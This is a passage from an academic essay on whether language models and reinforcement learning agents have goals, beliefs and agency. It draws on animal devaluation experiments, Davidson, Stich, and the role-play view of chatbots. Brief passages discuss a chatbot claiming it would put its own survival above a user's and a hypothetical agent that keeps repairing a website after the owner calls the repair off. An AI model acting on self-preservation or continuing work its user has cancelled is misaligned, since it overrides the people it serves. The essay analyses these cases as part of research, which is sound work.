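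Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to habits as well as metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that she maintains by acting on them, and this gives her goals beyond survival. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher, for example, works hard to write a good paper because failing would undermine that identity. An artificial system could in principle sustain itself in a similar way, but they argue that language models do not.

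A language model does not sustain itself, since people build, power and repair it, and its outputs leave its weights unchanged. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the text is only what the model works on, the network is a set of operations, and the hardware runs the same way whatever it computes. Nothing is good or bad for the model, because engineers chose the quantity that its training reduces and the model risks nothing by failing. It also starts only when someone gives it a prompt. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote its training text, but on this view those purposes are not the model's own.

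They also claim that a language model does not detect its own mistakes unless someone asks it to check, though it can often find them when asked. This is their weakest evidence, since they note that developers now build this kind of checking into models that reason before they answer. They concede that language agents come closer to meeting the third condition. An agent that writes plans and notes for itself shapes what it will do next, much as the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento* directs himself with notes and photographs. They still deny that it is a genuine agent, because it neither sustains itself nor has anything at stake.

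Dung makes an argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that can serve as a reply, although it was made in another context. Dung holds that a theory of agency should not exclude artificial agents before anyone has examined them, because it might then deny agency to a machine that worked and behaved exactly as a person does. This is an objection to any theory that requires living cells, but Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that a true working copy of a person would also sustain its own habits and identity.

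A better reply is that having something at stake differs from acting for an outcome. When a rat stops pressing a lever for pellets that have made it ill, the enactive view explains why the pellets matter to it, because a rat has to eat and avoid poison. It does not explain how the rat connects the lever with the pellets, and a rat with an overtrained habit has just as much at stake but goes on pressing. R-Max has nothing at stake, yet it selects its moves by their predicted results. To tell whether a system will change course when its goal loses value, we need to know how it connects its actions with their outcomes. The enactive conditions may be more useful for deciding whether the goal is the system's own.

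### Characters and the models that play them

A language model can write as a cheerful assistant in one conversation and as a jealous lover in the next, so it is unclear whose goals we are talking about. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose that the goals belong at most to the characters. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a participant in a dialogue, and the model continues the text as such a participant plausibly would. On this view, the system that produces the character has no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones, though the character can appear to have them.

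Shanahan and colleagues support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Unlike a human player, it had never settled on an object. Shanahan and colleagues think that it does not settle on a character either, which makes it more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. At any moment many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

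This explains some behaviour that is otherwise puzzling. If a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the champions, it is, on this view, playing a knowledgeable person of 2018, who would have believed this. Similarly, a chatbot that says it would put its own survival above a user's is saying what many human and fictional characters would say. It may be unclear whether such a character would try to preserve the hardware, the single conversation or every running copy. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chua and colleagues, who argue that where a model draws the boundary of its "self" can change its behaviour as much as a change of goals.

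If the goals belong to a character the model is playing, an experiment that seems to reveal the model's goals may reveal only which character the prompt set up. For example, a model playing a helpful assistant stops repairing a website when the user calls off the repair, but the same model might continue if its instructions described a stubborn contractor who always finishes a job. The belief-desire account could then describe both characters well and fail to describe the model at all. Shanahan and colleagues warn that such a character can still do harm, because with access to email or a bank account it can send real messages and move real money.

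Their argument is limited to models trained only to predict text, and they acknowledge that further training by reward may blur the distinction between a model and its characters. Commercial models receive a lot of this training, which is why Butlin counts them as agents. If training rewards a model for finishing repairs whichever character it plays, it may adjust the model's weights to produce whatever behaviour gets repairs finished, and we could no longer assign the goal to the character alone.

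Philosophers also disagree about whether the characters exist. Jonathan Birch argues that a lasting companion in a chatbot conversation is an illusion, since data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process one step of the conversation, and only the written record continues. Keeling and Street reply that the character arises between the user and the model as each anticipates the other, so it can persist while the machines change. They use Dennett's test to argue that the character plausibly has real beliefs and desires, because we cannot predict the conversation efficiently without attributing them.

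Their own comparison with the game Dungeons and Dragons shows how this could fail. Callum plays a subservient bard and Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Attributing desires to the queen helps us predict what she will do, but we predict it better by considering what Roberta wants from the game, so only the two players have minds. Attributing goals to the character in a chatbot conversation would likewise be unnecessary if the model had goals that explained what the character did. The view that characters really have goals is therefore stronger if Shanahan and colleagues are right that the model has none.

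### Whether there is a stable agent at all

Before we can ask what an agent wants, we have to be able to pick it out and recognise it again later. Perrier and Bennett argue that language agents often fail this requirement. They hold that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, stay the same through a single run, be recognisable from one run to another, and not contradict itself. A human body or a company's legal status normally ensures that these conditions are met, but a language agent has only text and a model that other agents may share.

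Views that reject the choice between the two accounts trace the problem to four features of language models. A model has no record of an exchange unless someone includes it in the input. It chooses words partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. Small changes in wording can alter its behaviour. Finally, it receives everything as a description, so a misleading sentence can change what it takes its situation to be.

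Designers add memory and tools to reduce these problems, but Perrier and Bennett think these additions do not eliminate them. A stored memory is more text for the model to read, and the model can still contradict it. If two agents use one model and partly overlapping memories, it is hard to say whether they are two agents or one. A log of the commands an agent has issued makes it easier to trace what happened, but the next command still comes from the same unpredictable source.

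Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that people are also forgetful, variable and easily swayed by wording. They answer that a person remains the same person however anyone describes her, whereas changing the description of a language agent can change the agent. They admit that how much this matters is largely an empirical question, and they ask developers to measure it before and after releasing a system.

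Of the four features, random choice is one of the less important, since it does not by itself rule out a goal, as the example of the mouse that went to the cheese 80% of the time shows. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for attributing goals. It already worries defenders of belief-desire explanations, and the animal account makes it no easier to attribute a dependable goal to an agent that changes course when the wording changes. Still, METR's finding that language agents can complete increasingly long tasks suggests that many of them keep to an objective for long enough to be useful. They might then have at least the short-lived goals that some defenders of belief-desire explanations accept.

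### Dung's five dimensions

Dung would profile a system on five dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. These dimensions come mostly from rival theories of agency, so a system can score well by one theory's standard and badly by another's. Chai and Railton's seven capacities, by contrast, describe what a single agent does, from perception to learning.

| Dimension | A minimal form | A fuller form |
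|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals helps to predict the system | It chooses actions by the value of their predicted outcomes |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt | It relies more on what it learns than on what its designers supplied |
| Efficacy | It acts on its surroundings under human supervision | It acts on the physical world without help |
| Planning | It has learned that some results are useful for later ones | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
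| Intentionality | It has beliefs that combine flexibly with each other and with different desires | It reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

Dennett's test thus sets the lowest level of goal-directedness, and the distinction between habit and goal-directed action sets a higher one. The belief-desire account contributes most to intentionality, although Dung adds reflection, which Davidson did not require. On Davidson's theory, the woman who walks to her kitchen for coffee acts for a reason even if she never thinks about whether it is a good one. Dung treats beliefs and reflection together as enough for intentional agency but leaves open whether something simpler would also be enough.

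With a profile, we can describe combinations that neither account can capture. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may plan years ahead and reflect on her reasons while having almost no efficacy. A game-playing system can act throughout a game without prompting and learn to give up points now for more later, but it affects only a virtual world and may have no beliefs. A language model without tools may reason well about a plan, but it waits for a prompt and needs a person to carry the plan out. If developers give it tools, its efficacy rises, but its beliefs may not change. Using the animal account alone, we could record only whether each system acts for outcomes, and using the belief-desire account alone, only whether its beliefs and desires cause what it does.

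The profile includes no method for weighing the dimensions against each other. Dung allows us to call one system more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. We therefore cannot rank the locked-in patient against the game player, and Dung sees no need to. The profile also does not settle whether agency requires consciousness. Dung defines all five dimensions without mentioning experience, but leaves open whether an unconscious system could in fact score highly on all of them.

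Researchers would also still disagree about individual scores in the profile. Dung thinks that we can best predict a large text-predicting model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Shanahan and colleagues deny that such a model has any goals, and Butlin counts the prediction as a function. They could agree about everything the model does and still score its goal-directedness differently. To settle whether a system chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, they would have to examine its algorithm or change the value of the outcomes, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats.

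## Whether beliefs and desires require language

A rat that passes both the devaluation test and the contingency test presses its lever because of what it has learned about pressing and because it wants the food. Heyes and Dickinson would call the press an intentional action. Donald Davidson would not, because he thought a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. If he was right, the animal account explains behaviour that the belief-desire account cannot cover, and the two are different kinds of explanation. If he was wrong, the animal account may be the belief-desire account with less demanding conditions.

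### A dog at the wrong tree

Davidson defended the view in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and argued for it at more length in "Rational Animals" (1982). The later essay opens with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and paws at the trunk of the oak, barking into its branches. According to Malcolm, anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

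Davidson asks exactly what the dog believes when we say it believes that the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree the cat climbed last time. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, because she may not know the oak's age. It is hard to make sense of this distinction for the dog. If we cannot tell such beliefs apart, it is doubtful that we are describing a belief at all.

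One could answer that the dog has a belief about that particular tree, however the dog thinks of it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is essential, but a creature with none of them is not clearly thinking about trees.

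Davidson admits that these points suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language. His full argument has three steps, and these points support only the first:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many others, and it can have desires and intentions only if it has beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of a belief.
3. To have the concept of a belief, it must have language.

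### The missing coin

Davidson supports the second step with an example. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Being surprised takes more than losing the belief that the coin was there. He must notice that what he believed differs from what he found, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. Davidson claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind.

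The example shows that someone who is surprised in this sense has the concept of a belief, but not that every believer can be surprised in this sense. A dog may dig where it buried a bone, find nothing and start digging elsewhere as a result. We can explain this by saying that it believed the bone was there and then stopped believing it, without adding that it considered its earlier belief and judged it false. Davidson could say that the dog was startled rather than surprised, but that would not show that it never believed the bone was there.

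Davidson discusses a harder case from Donald Weiss. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up with no language and no contact with other creatures. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that it will not bend. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much larger fire and hammers the metal into shape. Weiss concludes that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur has beliefs if he is surprised, but thinks Weiss's description takes the surprise for granted. A creature can distinguish shapes and sounds, learn, and respond to new things as it did to similar ones without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true.

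Davidson thinks we grasp this difference by talking to one another. A man bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but not tell how far away it was. If he could move, he could work out the distance by comparing two lines of sight. In the same way, two people who respond to the same object and talk about it each gain a second point of view, which lets them make sense of how the object really is. Davidson calls this *triangulation*. He offers it as an analogy and admits he does not know how to show that language is the only way to get the idea of objective truth. His argument therefore rests on this unproved step, as well as on another that his example does not establish.

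Davidson also accepts that we successfully explain what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, but he denies that this settles whether they have any. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. She might be justified, but she would be wrong, because the beliefs and desires that explain the path belong to the people who designed the missile. Davidson says that animals are a stronger case, because their behaviour is much more like ours and, when he wrote, we had no general and practical alternative for explaining it. The animal account is now a candidate, so a follower of Davidson could use it to explain the rat's lever pressing and attribute beliefs and desires only to people.

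### What Fido wants from the garden

*Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) argues that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs. We explain a man's trip to the refrigerator by saying that he wants a beer and believes there is one inside, and similar explanations work for dogs. Given our shared evolutionary history, it would be remarkable if a theory could explain dogs' behavior without beliefs and desires but could not be adapted to explain people's. The reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs is that we cannot say what they believe.

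Fido, a dog, sees his master bury a meaty bone and paws at the spot. He knows nothing about where bones come from, would ignore a blue whale's collarbone, and could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soya. It seems natural to say that Fido believes a bone is buried there, yet we would hesitate to attribute beliefs about bones to a person who was this ignorant and could not learn better.

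More research on Fido would not help us say what he believes. If psychologists found every combination of shape, texture and chemistry that makes him respond as he does to bones, it would be even less plausible to say he believes that an object with those chemical properties is in front of him, since only someone who knows chemistry could believe that. Stich thinks this is because we can say what someone believes only if her network of beliefs is broadly like ours. Davidson had made a similar point by asking whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about our earth at all, if they did not know that it circles a hot star.

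Stich sees this as a limit on what we can say, and thinks it would be perverse to conclude that creatures very different from us believe nothing. We would then have to deny beliefs to a scientist in the distant future whose theories were unlike anything we know. He separates two features that beliefs normally have. They interact with perception, desires and other beliefs in characteristic ways, and they have a content that we can express in a sentence. Fido may have states with the first feature but not the second. If we count these states as beliefs, it is hard to say when they are true. If we don't, whether something is a belief depends on how much the believer resembles us, which is no basis for a science of behaviour. Stich thinks the ordinary concept of belief leaves the question open, though he expects a scientific psychology to give up content first.

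The rat experiments are most useful for the first feature. Heyes and Dickinson would reply to Davidson that a rat that passes both tests has one state that works as a belief about what pressing brings and another that works as a desire for it. If a rat has learned to get pellets from a lever and sucrose from a chain, and stops pressing only when pellets lose their value, then it must know which food each action brings. It may not distinguish pellets from other small brown things that taste the same. We still can't state the rat's belief in the exact sentence that Davidson and Stich ask for, but we don't need one to predict which action the rat will give up.

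### Reasons confined to one setting

A believer should also be able to use what it knows in more than one task, and animals can be surprisingly limited in this. Susan Hurley discussed a chimpanzee called Sheba in "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003). Researchers showed Sheba two dishes of treats, gave the one she pointed to to another chimpanzee, and gave her the other. She kept pointing to the larger amount, and so got the smaller. When the researchers replaced the treats with numerals, she pointed to the smaller number and got the larger amount. When they brought the treats back, she pointed to the larger amount again.

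Hurley holds that an animal can act for a reason in one setting and be unable to use the same reason in another. She calls these settings "islands of practical rationality". Within an island, the animal must be able to make mistakes, and its reason must fit with its other abilities and desires. She accepts part of Davidson's claim that beliefs come in networks, but denies that a network must extend to every subject. A person who saw why she should point to the smaller numeral could use the same thought when looking at sweets, whereas Sheba apparently could not.

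This reply is good if thought comes in degrees. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson allows borderline cases but calls the difference between having beliefs and having none dramatic. But in "Turing's Test" (1990), he wrote that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it surely is in a developing child. If so, it is unclear why a chimpanzee with a small network should have no thoughts at all.

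José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), disputes a different part of the argument. He accepts that thinking about one's own thoughts requires language, because a creature needs sentences to hold a thought in mind and ask whether it is true. But he denies that having thoughts requires this ability. We can identify an animal's belief by asking what would have to be true for its action to get it what it wants. Malcolm's dog will reach the cat by scaling the oak only if the cat is up the oak. The cat isn't there, so the dog's belief is false, whether or not the dog has the concept of falsity. This gives the belief a truth value, which Stich thought such states might lack. But this method doesn't distinguish the belief about the oak from the belief about the oldest tree, since the dog's action would succeed in the same circumstances whichever belief it had.

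Dogs, chimpanzees and people can then share some kinds of agency without sharing all of them. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog, so it retreats and waits to see whether the dog will leave. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend protests, and she decides to leave it because she thinks it would be wrong to take it. The cat has no idea that the dog is a *reason* to stop, and O'Brien supposes that it cannot even recognise that it has more than one option. O'Brien still favours a general category of intentional agents that includes both. Its members have desires, revise their information when they encounter new facts, and can adjust when something gets in their way. Agents that can recognise reasons or decide between options form narrower kinds within it.

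Davidson has not shown that belief requires these narrower abilities. We can therefore treat the animal account as a less demanding version of the belief-desire account for animals that pass both tests. A sceptic can still object that associations might explain the results without anything as complex as belief, but that objection is about how the animal's knowledge works and does not depend on whether belief requires language.

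### When language comes first

A child reaches for things and learns what her movements do before she can talk about either. A language model develops in the opposite order. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and only later, if at all, on the results of its own outputs. The philosophers who argued about Malcolm's dog did not have such a system in mind. Davidson came closest in 1990, when he considered what a computer that answers in English would need in order to think.

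Donald Davidson did not rule out thought in machines. In *Representation and Interpretation*, a 1990 essay, he says that he would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if he learned that Dennett was made of silicon chips. He argues that the questioner learns too little in Alan Turing's test, in which the questioner exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. Sensible answers are evidence that thought produced them, but the thought may have been the programmer's. To find out whether the computer means anything by its words, the questioner has to see how they are connected with things in the world.

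Present-day language models do well on the requirement that beliefs come in networks. Davidson described a computer that failed it because it could report when a flight left Turin for London but had no information about what a flight is, where Turin is, or what Tuesday is. He noted that someone could add this information, and training on text has since added a great deal of it. A language model can give the facts about trees that Malcolm's dog lacks. It can also answer separately whether a cat went up the oak and whether the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. But a network of beliefs must also be largely consistent. In Davidson's example, someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If a model's answers change with irrelevant details of wording, it is less clear that they express any settled beliefs.

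It is harder to tell whether a model has the concept of a belief. Given the story about the coin, it can explain that the man is surprised because he thought the coin was there. But its training text contains many stories of people discovering they were wrong, so a correct answer might reflect only how people use the words. The training procedure is no better evidence. It changes a model's weights most when the model gave the actual next word a low probability, but this does not require the model to represent its earlier prediction as false.

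We also cannot establish that a model has language first and then infer that it has beliefs. Davidson's *Thought and talk* observes that speech depends on thought. Someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to utter words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that she is doing so. By this standard, a language model without beliefs or intentions produces sentences but does not speak. Paul Grice disagreed with Davidson about whether thought requires language, but *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (Bar-On 2019) explains that for Grice, too, meaning something in language requires an especially complex kind of thought.

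Davidson's requirement about history is the most serious obstacle. Suppose a woman learned the word "dog" from what he calls "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When she sees a dog and says "That's a dog", she is mistaken, because her word refers to cogs. What she means depends on what she learned the word from. Davidson concludes that a computer that has never experienced dogs, and has no memory of them, cannot mean *dog* by "dog", even if its sensors and program make it output "That's a dog" whenever one is nearby.

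On Davidson's premises, a model trained only on text probably has no beliefs, because he thought that in the most basic cases, thinkers must have dealt with the things they think about. The model is connected with dogs only through the people who wrote about them. A person can think about squid after only reading about them, and Davidson asks only that thoughts about squid "somehow" trace back to real ones. But that person learned words such as "water" and "arm" from water and arms, and can use these to understand the rest. The model learned all its words from other words, so it lacks the kind of direct contact that Malcolm's dog has had with cats.

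Language agents may satisfy more of these requirements. When an agent works on a website, it and its user can inspect the same log file. The agent can change a line, the user can see the site recover, and they can exchange messages about what happened. This resembles the arrangement Davidson wanted, in which a user and a machine respond to the same object. If the agent's training also included many such tasks, it would have a history of dealing with files, and might mean something by "file" before it meant anything by "dog". This conclusion is strange, but it fits the idea that thought comes in degrees. It also depends on whether changes made during training count as the right kind of history, and Davidson said he did not know exactly what kind is needed.

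### Fluency without the animal competence

Stich's difficulty with Fido is that we can't find a sentence that says what the dog believes, although its states seem to guide its behaviour as beliefs do. Such sentences are easy to find for a language model. If the model has a store of beliefs, that store may resemble ours closely enough to satisfy Stich's condition for content, because the model learned from text that people wrote. We are less sure whether the states behind its sentences guide what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein find evidence that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

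Suppose a language agent is repairing a website and says the owner needs it working by Friday to sell concert tickets. The owner then writes that she has cancelled the concert. The agent correctly replies that the repair no longer serves any purpose, but it keeps issuing repair commands. Its English is perfect and its reasoning about means and ends is sound, but neither affects its commands. On the animal account, this counts against saying that the agent was acting so that tickets could be sold. Davidson's theory of action gives the same result, because it holds that a reason explains an action only if it helped cause it. The same would apply to a person who behaved this way, although we would usually have plenty of other evidence that her words and actions were connected.

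Davidson also thought that wanting something takes more than representing it as a goal. Discussing chess computers, he says that an ordinary desire to win competes with other values, is shaped by experience, and fades with repeated frustration. A rat's desire for pellets can also change with experience, as when the pellets make it ill. A chess program may represent winning as its goal without any of these features, and so may a language model that writes fluently about wanting to win.

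Even if beliefs and desires require language, fluent language would therefore not be enough for them. When a person explains why she is doing something, we normally assume that she can also change course when the result stops mattering to her, because people have this ability before they learn to speak. We cannot assume that a language model has this ability, however well it explains itself, so we have to test for it separately.

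## Whether reinforcement learning agents choose actions for their outcomes

A game-playing network usually cannot describe its reasons for a move, so we have to test whether it acts for outcomes as we would test a rat, by changing what an outcome is worth or what leads to it. For the simplest reinforcement learning systems, we can predict the result without running the test, because we know exactly what they store.

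### A devaluation test in numbers

Suppose a system learns that a lever brings pellets, which are worth 10 to it, and a chain brings sugar, which is worth 8. It later comes across pellets somewhere else and finds that they are now worthless. The test is which it tries first when given a choice between the lever and the chain, with no food from either.

A model-free system has stored a value of 10 for the lever and 8 for the chain. The temporal difference error corrects an action's value only after the system takes that action. The system has not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their value, so the stored values are unchanged and it presses the lever. The number 10 contains no record that it came from pellets. If each update corrects half of the error, one press without food lowers the lever's value to 5, and the system switches to the chain. It would also switch if the pellets had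 kept their value, so comparing the two cases shows no effect of devaluation.

A model-based system stores what each action leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth. It works out an action's value when it has to choose, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its present value and adding the results:

Lever before: 1 × 10 + 0 × 8 = 10

Lever after: 1 × 0 + 0 × 8 = 0

The chain's value stays at 8, so the system now pulls the chain first. If the lever had brought pellets 90% of the time and sugar the other 10%, its value would have fallen from 9.8 to 0.8.

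Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review a third method, the successor representation. It stores how often the system can expect to reach each later state if it goes on behaving as it does now, with later visits counting for less. Applied to actions, it gives the value

Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) × R(s)

where M(a, s) is the expected number of visits to state s after action a, R(s) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all states. If we ignore the discount for delay, M is 1 for the lever and pellets and 0 for the lever and sugar. When the reward for pellets drops to zero, the lever's value drops to zero as well. The successor system therefore passes the devaluation test, and its choices are the same as those of the model-based system.

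Model-based and successor systems respond differently to a change in what leads to what. Suppose the lever opens a left hatch to pellets, and the chain opens a right hatch to sugar. The pellets are still worth 10. An experimenter puts each system in front of the open hatches, away from the lever and chain, and it finds that the two foods have swapped places. The model-based system replaces two links in its model and can then work out that the lever now leads to sugar and the chain to pellets. The successor system corrects its expectations for the hatches, but its entry for the lever still predicts one visit to pellets. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, the successor representation discards the individual transitions and keeps only their long-run totals. The system has to press the lever again before that total can change.

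| Kind of control | Lever and chain after training | After pellets become worthless | After the foods change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 8 | 0 and 8 | 10 and 8 |
| Model-based | 10 and 8 | 0 and 8 | 8 and 10 |

The contingency test, as researchers usually run it on rats, is a weaker test of such systems. Drummond and Niv (2024) list sensitivity to the outcome's value and sensitivity to the contingency as two predictions of Edward Tolman's theory that animals link actions to outcomes. But a model-free system can be sensitive to the contingency if it also stores a value for doing nothing. When free pellets arrive, the value of doing nothing rises until pressing the lever is no better. The system can learn this because the lever is available while the pellets arrive. This may be how the drugged rats of Alcaraz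 and colleagues passed the contingency test after failing the devaluation test. Changing what leads to what is a stricter test if the system learns about the change while the action is unavailable, as with the hatches.

### Why a brain might use both kinds of control

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, matched these computations to the results from rats. They identified habits with stored ("cached") values and goal-directed action with a search through the possible consequences. Devaluing an outcome does not by itself change a cached value, because the value does not include which outcome the action produces.

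They also asked why an animal would have both search and cached values, and answered that each is more accurate in different circumstances. Search makes good use of limited experience, since one discovery about the food immediately changes the value of every action that leads to it. But each further step of the search adds some error. Looking up a cached value adds almost none, although the value takes longer to learn. In their model, the brain uses whichever system's estimate of the action's value is less uncertain.

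Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. Search controlled both actions early in training. After long training, cached values controlled the lever press, while search still controlled the tray entry, which was only one step from the food. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, it had less experience of each, and search kept control of the lever press even after long training. Real rats show a similar pattern, and the model explains why overtraining produces habits in some experiments and not in others. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce this pattern, not to fit exact response rates.

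The model also offers a new explanation of why some rats have to taste a food again before they work less for it. Dickinson and Balleine hold that the rat has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the food reduces the search system's uncertainty about what it has already learned, so that this system controls behavior instead of the cached values. They predict that rats with damage to the caching system should not need the extra taste, whereas on the usual explanation they should.

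Many programs mix the two kinds of control by searching a few steps ahead and using a stored value for whatever lies beyond. Suppose the pellets are three steps from the lever, and a program searches two steps and relies on a stored value of 10 for the place it reaches. It will still press the lever after the pellets become worthless. To pass the test, a program has to search far enough ahead to reach the outcome that changed.

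Passing or failing the test also reveals less about the mechanism than the terms "goal-directed" and "habitual" imply. A rat that presses simply because the lever triggers pressing, with no stored value, fails in the same way as a rat with a cached value. Khamassi and Humphries (2012), in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, point out that researchers can safely call an animal's behaviour goal-directed or habitual only after the test. We can predict R-Max's result by reading its program, but with a large trained network we have to rely on observing behaviour almost as much as we do with a rat.

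### Networks that never receive their reward

Devaluation is hard to apply to a network like DQN because reward is usually not among its inputs. Only the training procedure receives changes in score, so a DQN frozen after training cannot detect that a target has stopped scoring and keeps shooting at it.

If the reward for shooting a target is removed and the network has no way to detect the change, it will keep shooting whatever kind of computation it performs, so this failure is poor evidence that it acts from habit. A rat would also keep pressing a lever for pellets if it had no chance to find out that the pellets had changed. Training the network again with the new reward doesn't solve the problem, because it would then learn from shooting at the target and getting nothing, just as a rat could learn during its test if pressing still delivered the pellets.

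One substitute is to make the value of an outcome depend on something the network can observe. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, did this in a simulated rat, although they built its parts by hand to match regions of the brain. They gave it the usual test, in which a rat eats its fill of one of two foods and then chooses between the levers that earned them. In the model, the sight of a lever activates a representation of its food, whose value depends on how full the rat is of that food. Like real rats, the simulated rat preferred the lever for the food it had not just eaten.

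An engineer could give a game-playing network a similar signal, such as a light that is red whenever pellets are worthless. But if the red light and the lever appeared together during training, the network could learn a rule such as "when the light is red, pull the chain", which would be a habit with a more complicated trigger. The network should therefore learn what the red light means only in places without the lever, and learn about the lever only when the light is off. Its first choice with both present would then be evidence of whether it chooses actions for their outcomes.

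Another substitute is to change the value inside the system. This is easy with R-Max, which stores its rewards in an editable table. In a trained network, researchers first have to find where the network represents the value of an outcome, if it does.

A third option is to give the network its recent rewards as an input, together with some memory. In an influential experiment reported in 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from one step to the next. Its inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. After they froze the weights, the network still adjusted its choices to new rewards through changes in its activity. On a standard laboratory task its choices looked model-based, which suggested that a model-free training method had produced a model-based learner.

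### Habits that look like planning

In the first step of the task, a subject chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to place *a* on 70% of trials and to place *b* on the other 30%, and choosing B does the reverse. The subject then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward drift over time. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the usual way to reach *b*.

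Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown that a system can produce the second pattern without looking ahead. They simulated several learners on a simplified version of the task, where the usual transition happened 80% of the time. One place gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. A reward in *a* was therefore a good sign that A was the right choice on the next trial.

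One of their learners used this sign as a cue. It treated each choice as occurring in one of four situations, depending on where the last trial had ended and whether it had brought a reward. Ordinary model-free learning then gave it four fixed responses:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

A subject that follows these rules will switch from A to B after a rare transition and a reward in *b*, just as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart because trials before the most recent one affected only the planner's choices.

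A second learner kept a running estimate of which place was currently better and had a fixed response for each possibility. It was harder to distinguish from a planner, because its choices looked very similar even over many trials, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could still separate the two by checking which learner's equations fitted the choices better, but this required knowing the alternatives in advance.

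In the original task, planning brings almost no advantage. The simulated planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 55.8%, while random choices won on 50%. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9% and the simple learner on 59.4%. The simplified task therefore increases the incentive both to plan and to learn a habit that imitates planning. Wang's network had a memory and received its last reward as input, which is all either imitation requires.

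A later paper, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, made such habits less useful by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A usually led to *b* for a while. A reward in *a* therefore had no lasting connection with choosing A. The same kind of change separates a model-based system from a successor representation in the example with the hatches.

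Reversal is a less decisive test for a trained network than for a rat. If a network practises over millions of trials that include many reversals, it can learn a fixed response to every recent history of transitions it is likely to meet, and so pass the test without planning. The test is informative only if training did not include similar changes, and even then a failure might show only that the network plans within a narrow range of circumstances. Researchers have therefore started to look for the plan itself inside the network.

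### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one wrong move can make a level impossible. In 2019 Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train DRC, a recurrent network that plays the game very well. It runs its three layers three times before each move, and each layer keeps a small set of numbers for every square of the board. The network solves more levels if it has to wait a few steps before its first move, which suggests that it may use the extra steps to plan.

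Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether a DRC network plans. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. They trained simple probes on the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. On most boards, the predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate.

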